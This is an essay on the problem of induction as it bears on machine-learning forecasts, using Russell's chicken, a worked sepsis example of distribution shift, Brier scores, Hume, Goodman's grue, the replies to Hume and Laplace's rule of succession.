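# Confident prediction, stable conditions and the problem of induction in automated science

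## What a confident prediction takes for granted

Inductive inference is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved cases or to a general law. A doctor reasons this way when she expects a drug to help the next patient because it helped the last hundred, as does a physicist who extends a fitted curve past the last measurement. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes machine learning as essentially automated induction. A program fits a rule to past examples, and people then apply the rule to new ones. Philosophers have argued for centuries about what, if anything, justifies the step from the observed to the unobserved, which is known as the problem of induction. Anyone who relies on a forecast faces a practical version of this problem, because the forecast may follow correctly from the data plus an assumption that conditions stay as they were, yet that assumption cannot be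 tested with those data.

The standard illustration comes from Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), which notes that domestic animals expect food when they see the person who usually feeds them, and describes a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and finally wrings its neck. The data are the mornings on which the man brought food, and the forecast is that he will bring food tomorrow. The forecast assumes that whatever made him bring food on those mornings will work in the same way on the next one. That assumption failed, although the data were accurate, and a perfect memory and flawless arithmetic would not have prevented the mistake. The record could not test the assumption, because a man who keeps a chicken as a pet and a man who is fattening it to eat act the same way until the day the second man kills it.

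The prediction made by Russell's chicken failed even though no law of nature had changed. In his chapter *On Induction*, Russell gives two reasons to doubt that the sun will rise tomorrow: a large body might strike the earth and stop its rotation, or the laws of motion might cease to hold. He finds only the second interesting, and it leads to the uniformity principle, David Hume's assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. For someone running a hospital, the first kind of doubt is more interesting, because the laws of physiology will hold next year but the patients, the tests and the diseases in circulation may all be different.

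Russell also insisted that "probability is always relative to certain data". Someone who has seen a great many white swans may soundly conclude that all swans are probably white, and the existence of black swans does not show that the reasoning was bad. Someone who also knows that colour varies a good deal within many species has more data and should arrive at a different probability. The chicken's confidence could likewise have been correct relative to the mornings it had seen, and its error was to treat this as confidence about the farm. On one view discussed in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), each induction rests on its own specific, local assumption rather than on the uniformity of nature. The chicken's missing assumption would then be one about the farmer's plans.

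### Exchangeability

In statistics, the assumption that conditions persist has a precise form called exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes an exchangeable sequence as "equally likely to appear in any order". Formally, (Z₁, …, Zₙ) has the same joint distribution as (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n)) for every permutation σ of the positions. A forecaster needs this to hold for past and future observations together, so that the next observation could just as well have come earlier.

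A stronger and more familiar assumption is that the data are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. This means that every observation comes from the same probability distribution and that no observation changes the probabilities of the others. Such data are always exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be independent. If three of ten patient charts record an infection and two charts are drawn at random without replacement, the chance of an infection followed by no infection is 3/10 × 7/9, and the chance of the reverse order is 7/10 × 3/9. Both equal 7/30, so order does not matter and the draws are exchangeable. They are not independent, because an infection on the first draw lowers the chance of one on the second from 3/10 to 2/9.

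The difference between exchangeability and independence matters for learning. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, one of which lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, and tosses it repeatedly. Before the first toss, the chance of heads is 50%. After one head it is 82%, because that head is evidence about which coin was picked. The tosses are exchangeable but not independent. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) cites Bruno de Finetti's theorem that every infinite exchangeable sequence is, like this one, a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. If the coin's bias were known, the tosses would be i.i.d., and no run of heads would be a reason to change the forecast for the next toss.

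The life of Russell's chicken clearly violates exchangeability, because the slaughter can follow a hundred feedings but cannot precede them. Statisticians test exchangeability with a permutation test. They compute a statistic from the data in the order observed, recompute it for every reordering, and find the fraction of reorderings that give a value at least as large. If that fraction is very small, order probably matters. The test could not have warned the chicken, because a hundred identical feedings look the same in every order, so the fraction is always 1 whatever statistic the tester picks. With a more varied record, the test can detect that order matters, but only in the part of the sequence that has already happened.

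### Distribution shift

Distribution shift occurs when the data a model is used on come from a different probability distribution than its training or calibration data. Researchers classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y changes. P(X) describes how often each input occurs, P(Y) how common each outcome is, and P(Y|X) how probable an outcome is given the input.

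A deliberately simple example is a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, only from whether the patient has a fever. Of 1,000 imaginary patients, 200 have a fever, and 80 of those have sepsis. Among the 800 without a fever, 20 have sepsis. The model therefore gives a 40% probability of sepsis for a patient with a fever and 2.5% for one without, and both figures are exactly right under these conditions.

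In covariate shift, the mix of patients, P(X), changes, but the probability of each outcome for a given kind of patient, P(Y|X), stays the same. A hospital might cancel planned surgery, for instance, so that a larger share of its ward patients have a fever. The model's probabilities remain right for each kind of patient. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and used on older ones. In practice, such a model can still do badly if it had few older patients to learn from.

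In label shift, the disease becomes more or less common but the patients who have it look the same as before, so P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) does not. Suppose sepsis doubles from 100 to 200 patients per thousand. As before, 80% of septic patients and about 13% of the others have a fever. Of the 267 patients who now have a fever, 160, or 60%, have sepsis.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X) itself, so the same symptoms now go with a different probability of disease. If a new virus is going round, for example, only 20 of 200 patients with a fever might now have sepsis.

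| Conditions (per 1,000 patients) | Patients with a fever | Sepsis among them | Sepsis among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 40% | 2.5% |
| Covariate shift | 267 | 40% | 2.5% |
| Label shift | 267 | 60% | 5.5% |
| Concept shift | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |

A hospital can count fevers on the day patients arrive, but confirmed diagnoses come later. Suppose the count rises from 200 to 267 per thousand patients. Staff who assume covariate shift will keep their estimate that a feverish patient has a 40% chance of sepsis. Staff who assume label shift can calculate from the new count that the frequency of sepsis is now 20%, and raise their estimate for a feverish patient to 60%. Both calculations are correct given their assumptions, and staff cannot tell from fever counts alone which assumption is right, however many they collect. In the example of concept shift, the count does not change.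 More generally, *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (Tasche, 2026) states that when only the inputs from the new conditions are available, meaningful prediction of the outcomes is not feasible without some assumption about the nature of the shift.

Outside knowledge can favour one assumption over another. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) associates label shift with problems in which the outcome causes the inputs, so the fact that sepsis causes fever favours assuming label shift. When part of the old relationship still holds, analysts can often correct at least partly for what has changed. Concept shift is harder to correct for because, as *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) explains, the learned mapping from features to outcomes no longer holds.

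Real cases seldom involve only one kind of shift. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off Epic Systems' widely used sepsis-alert model. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the decision to spurious alerts after Covid-19 changed the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis. That is concept shift, but the paper also mentions changes in who the patients were. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of patients triggering an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before a hospital system's first Covid-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The study did not measure whether the alerts were right. Cancelled operations had left a sicker group of patients in hospital, which would raise the share even if the model worked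 perfectly. But the cancellations would not raise the number of alerts, which went up by 43%.

Butler and colleagues think that several components usually shift at once in healthcare. Sometimes the definition of the outcome changes. When medical authorities replaced the Sepsis-2 criteria, which were based on inflammation, with Sepsis-3, which is based on organ dysfunction, they changed which patients count as septic even though no patient's health had changed.

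### Calibration, coverage and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives 30% to each of 200 events, about 60 of them should happen. The fever model is perfectly calibrated under the original conditions, since 80 of the 200 patients given 40% have sepsis, as do 20 of the 800 given 2.5%. A forecaster who gives every patient 10% is also perfectly calibrated under those conditions, because 100 of the 1,000 patients have sepsis, so calibration alone doesn't show that a forecast distinguishes between patients.

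The Brier score depends on both qualities. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 40% scores 0.36 if the patient has sepsis and 0.16 if not. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, gives two reference points: a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who gives everyone the base rate scores 0.09 when that rate is 10%. The fever model scores 0.0675.

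The Brier score is a proper score, so a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting the true probabilities. If the true probability is q and the stated one is p, the expected score is p² − 2pq + q, which is smallest at p = q. An error of 10 percentage points adds only 0.01 to the expected score. Even with perfect probabilities, the expected score is above zero unless every outcome is certain in advance.

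Coverage is the share of cases in which a prediction interval or set contains the true outcome. Suppose a hospital forecasts that patients will stay between three and nine days. If 90 of 100 patients do, five leave sooner and five leave later, coverage is 90%. This is an average, so it can hide differences between groups. Coverage would also be 90% if it were 95% for the four-fifths of patients without a fever and 70% for the rest. If a new infection then added a week to every stay, all 90 patients who used to fall inside the interval would fall outside it, and only the five who would have gone home after a day or two would fall inside. Coverage would drop to 5%, although the interval would be as wide as before.

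Under concept shift, patients to whom the fever model gives a 40% chance of sepsis now have it only 10% of the time. A model with a flawless record is therefore off by 30 percentage points on the patients doctors worry about. Yet its Brier score improves from 0.0675 to 0.0555, so a hospital that watched only the score would conclude that the model was getting better. The score improves because sepsis has become rarer overall, falling from 100 cases per thousand patients to 40, and rare events are easier to score well on. Hoessly warns against comparing Brier scores across populations for this reason. A forecaster who still gives every patient a 10% chance now scores 0.042, which is better than the model.

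### Random variation, ignorance and model uncertainty

A forecaster can be unsure for different reasons, and more data helps with only some of them. Aleatoric uncertainty is the random variation in outcomes that remains even when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance, which more data or better theory could in principle reduce. If 40% of 200 feverish patients have sepsis, the estimated rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. With 20,000 patients, the error falls to about a third of a point, but it is no easier to tell whether the next feverish patient has sepsis. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that even this division depends on the model. A blood test that distinguished septic patients from the others would make much of the apparently random variation predictable.

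"More data" usually means more of the same data, which can be useless, as *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves. In its example, a hidden fair coin J determines the outcome in region 1 and has no influence on region 0. All the training data come from region 0. The uncertainty about region 1 is one bit, all of it ignorance, and remains one bit after a million observations from region 0. A single observation from region 1 removes it. In the chicken's case, J is whether the farmer keeps birds for eggs or for meat, region 0 is the time before a bird is fully grown, and the useful observation is the fate of an older hen.

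Young also shows that a little overlap between the regions helps less than one might hope. In a noisy version of the same example, if one observation in a thousand comes from region 1, at least a quarter of the original uncertainty remains after 500 observations.

Young's forecaster has J on the list of possibilities and gives it even odds. Russell's chicken is confident because it has no such hypothesis. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the hypotheses and variables under consideration include the truth, though some papers use the phrase for epistemic uncertainty in general. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, calls this doubt ontological uncertainty and argues that whatever lies outside a model's specification does not widen the error bars; "it does not appear at all". The fever model is an example. After 20,000 patients, its estimate is 40%, give or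 take a third of a percentage point, but once the virus arrives the true figure is 10%.

Fauriat goes further and holds that no formal method can address this kind of doubt from inside the model. That seems right before the change. Afterwards, outcomes provide evidence of it, even to someone who has never heard of the virus. If the model were still correct, the hospital should expect about 12 cases of sepsis among the first 30 feverish patients, and the chance of three or fewer would be roughly 3 in 10,000. A ward that checks its forecasts against confirmed diagnoses would therefore find out within weeks that something was wrong. The chicken cannot do the same, because it is killed the first time its prediction fails.

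## Hume's argument about past and future, and the replies

Hospital staff who have checked their ward's sepsis forecasts every week for a year know how accurate the forecasts were that year. To rely on the forecasts next week, they have to assume that next week will resemble the weeks they checked. In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume looked for an argument that would support this kind of assumption and found none. He returned to the question in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), using bread as his main example. We can see bread's colour and feel its weight, but we cannot perceive whatever makes it nourishing. Yet anyone who has eaten bread expects the next similar loaf to be nourishing too. Hume accepted that people draw this inference, and he was willing to allow that they draw it justly. But he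 wanted to see the reasoning, because the proposition that such bread has always nourished him differs from the proposition that other bread like it will.

### The dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. Every argument is either demonstrative, which means that it uses reason alone, or probable, which means that it draws on experience.
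2. The step from past loaves to the next one presupposes the uniformity principle.
3. A demonstrative argument establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction.
4. Anyone can deny the uniformity principle without contradiction, so no demonstrative argument supports it.
5. Every argument from experience presupposes the uniformity principle.
6. An argument cannot support a principle that it presupposes, so no argument from experience supports the uniformity principle either.
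7. Without an argument for the principle, no chain of reasoning leads from past loaves to the next one.
8. An inference with no chain of reasoning behind it is not justified.

If all of this is right, nobody is justified in expecting the next loaf to nourish.

Hume's case against demonstration rests on what people can conceive. Nobody can coherently conceive that three times five is not half of thirty, but anyone can imagine something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow yet tastes of salt or feels like fire, or trees that flourish in December and decay in June. We do not believe these things will happen, but they involve no contradiction, so reason alone cannot rule them out. The no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory make a similar point about algorithms. Hume's argument rules out a proof that the next loaf *will* nourish, but perhaps not a proof that it *probably* will. Bayesians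 have tried to give a proof of the second kind, though their calculations start from a model and prior probabilities that arguably bring in empirical assumptions.

The other half of the dilemma is that arguments from experience cannot prove that the future will resemble the past, because, as Hume wrote, "all these arguments are founded on the supposition of that resemblance". This applies to the answer most people would give first, that relying on the past has worked so far. It has, but concluding that it will keep working means relying on the past again.

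Hume also considered a more sophisticated answer, that the loaves we have eaten show that bread has a power to nourish, and this power will produce the same effect again. He replied that experience shows at most that those particular loaves had the power when we ate them. Bread's "secret nature" might change without any change in how it looks or feels, which would be concept shift. Hume remarked that this sometimes happens with some objects, and asked why it could not happen with all of them.

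### Scepticism or psychology

Philosophers disagree about whether Hume accepted the last premise on the list, about justification. Most readers have taken him for a sceptic who thought inductive inferences are unjustified. Don Garrett and David Owen read him as making a psychological claim, that people do not arrive at their expectations by reasoning.

The *Treatise* gives this second reading a good deal of support. Hume asks whether experience works on us through the understanding or the imagination. He answers that it works through the imagination, which passes from one idea to another because the two have so often come together. The *Enquiry* calls this custom or habit, and gives the example of a small child who burns a finger on a candle and then keeps away from candles. If justifying the child's expectation takes a long and subtle argument, the child cannot have acquired it through that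 argument.

Hume's complaint about circular reasoning would be odd in a purely psychological inquiry, since people often reason in circles. He also wrote that if we suspect the course of nature may change, "all experience becomes useless". He summed up by saying he was "quite satisfied" as an agent but, as a philosopher, still wanted to learn the foundation of the inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an intermediate reading, on which Hume denied that induction rests on the faculty of reason but did not deny that it has some rational basis. This reading fits the fact that he went on to give rules for telling good causal inferences from bad ones.

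The sceptical problem became famous surprisingly late. Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* (2024), finds almost no mention of it in nineteenth-century logic books. The editor of an 1894 edition of the *Enquiry* wrote a 25-page introduction that does not mention the circularity. John Stuart Mill used the phrase "the problem of induction" for a different puzzle, which is why a single instance is sometimes enough to establish a general rule while countless instances are sometimes not. By Norton's account, Russell's 1912 chapter began the revival. Russell set the psychology aside by separating the fact that past regularities cause expectations, as they did in his chicken, from the question whether there is any reasonable ground for those expectations. Whatever Hume intended, a person deciding whether to trust a forecast needs to know whether there is a reasonable ground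 for expecting it to hold.

### Grue

Even if we grant that the future will resemble the past (the uniformity principle), we still don't know what to expect. The future resembles the past in some respects and differs from it in others, and the principle does not specify which. For example, someone who has been under 40 on every birthday so far should not expect to be under 40 on all the rest.

Nelson Goodman made this difficulty precise in 1955 with an invented colour word. Given a future date, say 1 January 2030, a thing is "grue" if someone observes it before then and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. Every emerald anyone has examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. If a hundred green emeralds support the conclusion that all emeralds are green, then by the same rule a hundred grue emeralds support the conclusion that all emeralds are grue. The first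 conclusion implies that an emerald dug up in 2031 will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue. No emerald has to change colour for the second to be true. Observations made before 2030 cannot favour either conclusion, because both predict the same things until then.

Which hypothesis counts as simpler depends on the language one starts with, as *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains in its account of the riddle. An obvious reply to the riddle is that "green" is simple, while "grue" is contrived and has a date in its definition. But suppose that a community grows up with "grue" and "bleen", which applies to things that are blue if observed before 2030 and green otherwise. To explain "green" to these people, we would have to say that it means grue if observed before 2030 and bleen otherwise, so for them "green" is the word with a date in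 its definition.

Goodman's own answer was that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have long used the word in predictions that came true. As an answer to Hume this would be circular, since it appeals to past success. But Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, stresses that Goodman was asking which generalizations deserve the kind of trust that scientists give to their best current models. He was not asking for justified expectations about the future, which we may have to do without.

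Entrenchment does not quite answer that question either. Corfield, in *Projection and Projectability*, gives an example in which an invented word supports good predictions. Let an "emeraphire" be an emerald if someone observes it before the chosen date and a sapphire otherwise. Then, taking sapphires to be blue, all emeraphires are grue. Predictions that use a familiar word can also fail. Every leaf a person examines from May to July may be green, but nobody expects the same in November.

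Corfield argues that the emeralds differ from the leaves because of our background knowledge. Given what we know of mineralogy and optics, we can conceive of no way for the date on which someone first sees an emerald to affect its colour, but we know that the season affects the colour of leaves. He draws a similar contrast between emeralds and the coins in his pocket. All the coins may be silver, but he could add a copper one at any moment, whereas he cannot make a blue emerald.

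### Which variables to include

In his chapter on machine learning, Corfield argues that grue and distribution shift belong to the same general problem. Anyone who collects data chooses which features to record. If we included the time and place of each observation in the inputs, every prediction about a new day or a new town would involve covariate shift, because no old observation has the new date or location. We usually leave such variables out because we believe they make no difference.

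The choice of inputs can make a covariate shift appear or disappear. In one of Corfield's examples, a program learns to read handwritten digits, and the top left pixel is dark in 80% of the training images but only 20% of the test images. There is a covariate shift if that pixel is among the inputs. If the pixel has nothing to do with which digit a person wrote, we can drop it, and the shift goes away. In another example, the task is to predict whether people will like a certain film. Most people in the training data loved or hated some other film, but many people in the test data are indifferent to it. Most of us would use what we know about films and audiences to decide whether to ignore opinions of the other film because they made no difference in training. Corfield thinks we would be much less confident if we had the same numbers with meaningless labels.

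The features a program uses need to be distributed the same way in both sets of data and to have the same relationship to the outcome in both. Matching the distributions is not enough, because a program that used no features would have no shift in its inputs but could not tell a 3 from an 8.

The imaginary hospital whose sepsis model uses only fever shows how close this is to Goodman's riddle. One hypothesis is that 40% of feverish patients have sepsis. Another is that the rate is 40% for those who arrive before a certain date and 10% for those who arrive later. The records from before that date fit both equally well. The second hypothesis looks as contrived as grue, but it would be true if a new virus started to circulate on that date and lowered the rate to 10%.

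Corfield notes that this kind of problem can arise because someone overlooked a feature of how the data came about, and that including the feature would have left only covariate shift. If the hospital recorded whether the virus was circulating, the rate of sepsis among feverish patients would stay at 40% when it was absent and 10% when it was present. The concept shift would become a change in how often each condition occurs. The hospital still couldn't learn the 10% figure from its old records, which contain no patients from the time of the virus, but its staff would know which figure they were missing.

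It may be harder to judge which features to trust when people cannot perceive them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) connects Goodman's riddle with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that a neural network misclassifies them. Researchers trace this weakness to features that help the network predict but mean nothing to people. The paper raises the possibility that the same features might explain how networks outperform people at tasks such as predicting how proteins fold. Such a feature could be dependable, like "green", or misleading, like "grue", and our sense of which words sound natural does not help us tell which.

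### Inference to the best explanation

If a fair coin is tossed 20 times, the chance that it lands heads every time is about one in a million. Anyone who saw this happen would conclude that the coin was biased and expect more heads. David Armstrong, Laurence BonJour and John Foster defend induction in a similar way. They argue that if bread has reliably nourished people, that regularity needs an explanation. Saying that all bread nourishes only extends the regularity to more cases, so they think the explanation has to be a law of nature that makes bread nourish. The best law to infer, they argue, is one that holds for unobserved cases as well as observed ones. All three think that inference to the best explanation differs from simply extending a pattern, and that reason alone can justify it.

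The two kinds of inference may not really be different. Gilbert Harman treated ordinary induction as a special case of inference to the best explanation, and if he was right, the defence assumes what it sets out to justify. Even if the two are distinct, the defence faces a harder objection, because it still has to explain why the law should extend beyond the cases observed. A law under which bread nourishes people only until midnight tonight would account for every loaf anyone has eaten. Foster replies that a law restricted to a particular period is more mysterious than one that holds at all times.

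This reply is fairly convincing for the fundamental laws of physics, where we know of nothing that could make tonight different. It is much less convincing for the regularities that most forecasts depend on. The man is fattening the chicken, which explains its hundred breakfasts well but applies only for a limited period. To anyone who knows how farms work, this explanation is hardly mysterious and may well be the better one, because which explanation is best depends on what else one knows. Norton objects more broadly that philosophers have not agreed on what counts as an explanation, let alone on how to pick the best one.

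### Using induction to defend induction

Other philosophers accept that the argument from past success is circular but deny that the circularity is harmful. James van Cleve (1984) argues that most of the inductive inferences he has drawn from true premises have had true conclusions, so most inductive inferences from true premises have true conclusions. His premises don't include the claim that induction is reliable, but he uses an inductive rule to reach that conclusion. Philosophers call this rule-circularity, to distinguish it from the useless kind of argument that includes its conclusion among its premises.

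Van Cleve defends the use of the rule by relying on an externalist view of justification. On this view, a person who reasons by a reliable rule from justified premises gains a justified belief, whether or not she can show that the rule is reliable. Defenders of rule-circularity can also point to deduction. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts that *p* is true and that *p* implies *q*, but will not conclude *q*. Achilles gets it to accept a further premise, that if both of those things are true then *q* is true, but the tortoise still will not draw the conclusion. Adding more premises does not help. If even deduction cannot be justified to someone who refuses to use it, it seems unfair to demand more of induction.

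But bad rules can be defended in the same way. Wesley Salmon imagined a counterinductivist, who expects whatever has usually happened in the past not to happen next time. His predictions keep failing, but by his own rule, each failure is a further reason to expect the next prediction to succeed. In Igor Douven's variation, a community of scientists always infers the *worst* explanation of its data. Their theories do terribly, and the worst explanation of this is that their method is reliable, so they conclude that it is.

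David Papineau (1992) replies that the inductive defence of induction is "not supposed to do very much". He grants that it will not persuade a counterinductivist or a sceptic, but it lets people who already reason inductively check that their beliefs are consistent. This claim is more modest than the one Hume was challenging, but it still has substance because the check can fail. If most past inductions had gone wrong, an inductivist would have to conclude that most inductions go wrong. An organization does the same sort of check when it runs its forecasting model on old data. A poor result is a good reason to distrust the model, but a good result supports trusting it tomorrow only for someone who already assumes that tomorrow will be similar.

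Norton doubts that induction would pass the test. People see patterns where there are none and credit a cure to whatever treatment they happened to try, so van Cleve's premise about his own past inferences may well be false. A bigger problem is that van Cleve says he will assume we know how to exclude words like "grue". His rule supports contradictory conclusions about emeralds unless such words are excluded, so it depends heavily on knowledge that is not part of the rule.

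### Local facts in place of a universal rule

Mill wondered why one instance is sometimes enough to support a generalisation. In particular cases, background knowledge is a natural answer. Marie Curie prepared a single sample of radium chloride and inferred that all samples would have the same crystalline form. She could do this because nineteenth-century scientists already knew a lot about how crystals behave. In Corfield's example, a traveller in a rainforest sees an unfamiliar animal suckling its young and immediately infers a lot about its anatomy and genetics. But if the first 20 animals of the species all have a bald patch, he is more likely to suspect a skin disease than to conclude that the whole species is bald.

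Norton builds a general theory on examples like Curie's. According to his material theory of induction, there are no universal rules of inductive inference, and each inference depends on facts about its subject. We can reasonably infer from a few samples that bismuth melts at 271°C because chemical elements are generally uniform in their physical properties. Norton says "generally" because some elements, such as sulphur, come in several forms with different melting points. He argues that Hume's problem cannot even be stated within his theory, because the problem is to justify a universal rule or principle.

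Samir Okasha reached a similar position earlier. He argued that following an inductive rule means assuming that the world is arranged in a certain way, and that an empiricist should make such assumptions only provisionally. Elliott Sober and Okasha also accuse Hume of a logical error. Every inductive inference presupposes something, but it doesn't follow that they all presuppose the same thing, just as everyone's having a mother doesn't mean that one woman is everyone's mother. Sober says that if we were asked why we expect the sun to rise tomorrow, we would cite a well-confirmed theory of planetary motion, not the uniformity of nature.

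But the theory of planetary motion needs support too, and so do the facts that support it, so the circle becomes a regress. Norton illustrates this with perpetual motion machines. We are sure that nobody can build one because energy is conserved. We believe that energy is conserved because of a long list of results like those Hermann von Helmholtz described in a lecture in the winter of 1862–63, covering falling weights, steam engines, chemical reactions and electric currents. These results rest on measurements by James Joule and many others. Norton isn't alarmed by the regress, since each step is ordinary science. But Sober thinks that Hume's sceptical conclusion survives even though his argument for it fails.

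John Worrall and Thomas Kelly ask how such a process could begin, since someone who knew only particular observations would have no general fact to warrant the first generalization. Norton (2025), in a précis of *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, replies by comparing the process to building an arch, which scaffolding holds up until the stones support one another. A scientist may provisionally adopt a general hypothesis and draw conclusions from it. She thereby takes on an "inductive debt", which she must later repay by finding independent support for the hypothesis. Ancient astronomers estimated the distances of the planets by supposing that the spheres carrying them were packed together as closely as possible, but no independent support for this was ever found. Copernicus's hypothesis that the planets go round the sun also gave distances, and Newton's mechanics eventually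 provided ample support for it.

Norton admits that the arch contains circles. For example, archaeologists use radiocarbon dating to check dates from historical records, and use historical records to calibrate radiocarbon dating. He considers a circle harmful only if it produces a contradiction or leaves the matter undecided, and he thinks further investigation normally resolves both problems.

This may not resolve Hume's doubt. A physics could agree with the textbooks until midnight tonight and differ from them afterwards. Its claims could support one another just as the textbooks' claims do, and it would fit every experiment so far. Norton expects new evidence to end the competition between rival systems by favouring one of them, but no evidence gathered before midnight can favour either of these. He also says that such competitors do not arise in mature sciences. This fairly describes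 which theories scientists take seriously, but Hume's question was what entitles them to ignore the others.

Okasha offers Bayesian updating as an example of induction without rules, though updating by Bayes' theorem looks very much like a rule. According to *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, Kelly thinks the natural way to challenge Norton is to find cases where people seem to generalize rationally without knowing any relevant local facts. Job de Grefte, in *Epistemic Benefits of the Material Theory of Induction*, questions Norton's claim to have dissolved the problem, and suspects that the claim depends on an externalist view of justification, like van Cleve's. Norton rejects this and regards his theory as an account of how evidence supports propositions, whatever anyone believes.

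The material theory is more useful as advice to forecasters than as an answer to a determined sceptic. Forecasters who follow it focus on the facts that make a record relevant rather than on the record's length. For the fever model, the relevant fact was which infections were going round.

### Assumptions that need no argument

Some philosophers think that Hume asked for something nobody should expect to have. Hans Reichenbach and, more recently, Gerhard Schurz argue only that inductive methods will do well in the long run if any available method does. Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned the demand itself, asking what sort of information would convince someone about the future if information about the past never could. He thought that some principles are the hinges on which inquiry turns and do not themselves need support. A doctor who compares this year's patients with last year's takes it for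 granted that the writing in the old charts has not changed on its own, and to prove that first she would have to trust some other record.

Crispin Wright (2004) developed this into a theory of entitlement. An entitlement is a right to accept something without evidence for it, and Wright holds that we are entitled to accept the uniformity principle. P. F. Strawson had earlier argued that we can ask whether a particular inference meets inductive standards but not whether the standards themselves are justified, just as we can ask whether an act is legal but not whether the whole legal system is.

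Salmon objected that relying on postulates nobody can justify is "tantamount to making scientific method a matter of faith". BonJour made a related complaint about Strawson, that learning an inference meets our usual standards does not tell us whether its conclusion is likely to be true, which is what we wanted to know. Strawson accepted that whether induction will keep succeeding is a separate, factual question.

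Wright's answer is also too general to help with Goodman's problem. Even if we are entitled to believe that the future will resemble the past, this does not favour "green" over "grue". Nor does it entitle a hospital to assume that 40% of feverish patients will continue to have sepsis, since we expect evidence for that sort of claim.

### Popper's alternative

Karl Popper agreed with Hume that induction cannot be justified. He argued that any principle of induction would itself be learned from experience, so we would need a second principle to justify it, a third to justify the second, and so on. But he denied that science needs induction. On his account, scientists propose bold conjectures and then try to refute them. If a hypothesis implies that a certain loaf will nourish and the loaf turns out to be poisonous, it follows by deduction alone that the hypothesis is false. No number of nourishing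 loaves would have proved the hypothesis true, but a scientist who claims only to refute hypotheses does not need such a proof.

This is an attractive description of how people can learn from a change after it has happened, but it is less helpful to someone who must act beforehand. Nobody has refuted the hypothesis that bread always nourishes people, or the hypothesis that it has nourished them until today and will poison them from now on. Deduction alone gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Yet people still eat bread, and an engineer who has to choose between a thoroughly tested theory and an untested one will use the tested one to build a bridge.

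Popper responded by calling a hypothesis corroborated if it has stood up well to severe tests. But if corroboration only describes how a hypothesis has done so far, it gives an engineer no reason to prefer one theory over another when designing a bridge that will open next year. If it does give her a reason, that is because theories that have passed tests can be expected to keep passing them, which is an inductive inference. Salmon concluded that a science that kept strictly to Popper's rules could not make predictions at all.

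### From one principle to many assumptions

Wright defends the uniformity principle as a whole, but most of the other replies depend on more specific assumptions. Norton and Okasha rely on them openly. Van Cleve needs to know which words to exclude from his rule, and Foster needs to know which explanations are mysterious. In most practical cases, both must learn this from the subject being studied. Popper's conjectures are also specific, and he expects scientists to give them up when they fail a test.

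Hume's question about bread applies to each of these assumptions too, and any answer would have to appeal to more experience. But someone can discover that an assumption about a particular domain is false, whereas the claim that the future resembles the past is too vague to check in this way. For example, a hospital can test its patients for a new virus, but someone has to run the tests because the records used to make the forecast don't contain the results.

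## How calculated certainty grows while nothing changes

Hume's argument may still allow a proof that a regularity will probably continue. In 1774 Pierre-Simon Laplace published a calculation that looks like one. He concluded that if something has happened s times in n trials, the probability that it will happen next time is (s + 1)/(n + 2). John Venn later named this the rule of succession. *The sun always rises?* (2009) quotes a passage in which Laplace counted 1,826,213 days in five thousand years of history and gave odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise the next day.

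### Laplace's rule

Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown probability of success, θ, and that before the first trial all values of θ from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Statisticians call the probabilities assigned before seeing any data a prior, and this one is a uniform prior. Thomas Bayes had already made the same choice because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it makes every possible number of successes equally likely in advance.

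Each possible number of successes in n trials, from 0 to n, is equally likely, so an unbroken run of n successes has probability 1/(n + 1). Likewise, an unbroken run of n + 1 has probability 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second probability by the first gives the probability that a run of n will continue for one more trial, (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a mixed record, let C(n, s) be the number of orders in which s successes can occur in n trials. Any one of those orders has probability 1/[(n + 1)C(n, s)]. The same order followed by one more success has probability 1/[(n + 2)C(n + 1, s + 1)]. Dividing this by the previous probability gives the probability that the next trial succeeds, which simplifies to (s + 1)/(n + 2).

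If Russell's chicken could do this calculation, then after 1,000 feedings it would give the next one a probability of 1,001/1,002, leaving about a 0.1% chance that it won't be fed. After n feedings, the probability of m more in a row is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so the probability of another 1,000 is 1,001/2,001, barely more than half. This probability shrinks towards zero as m grows, so the rule gives zero probability to the law that the man will always bring food, however long the record.

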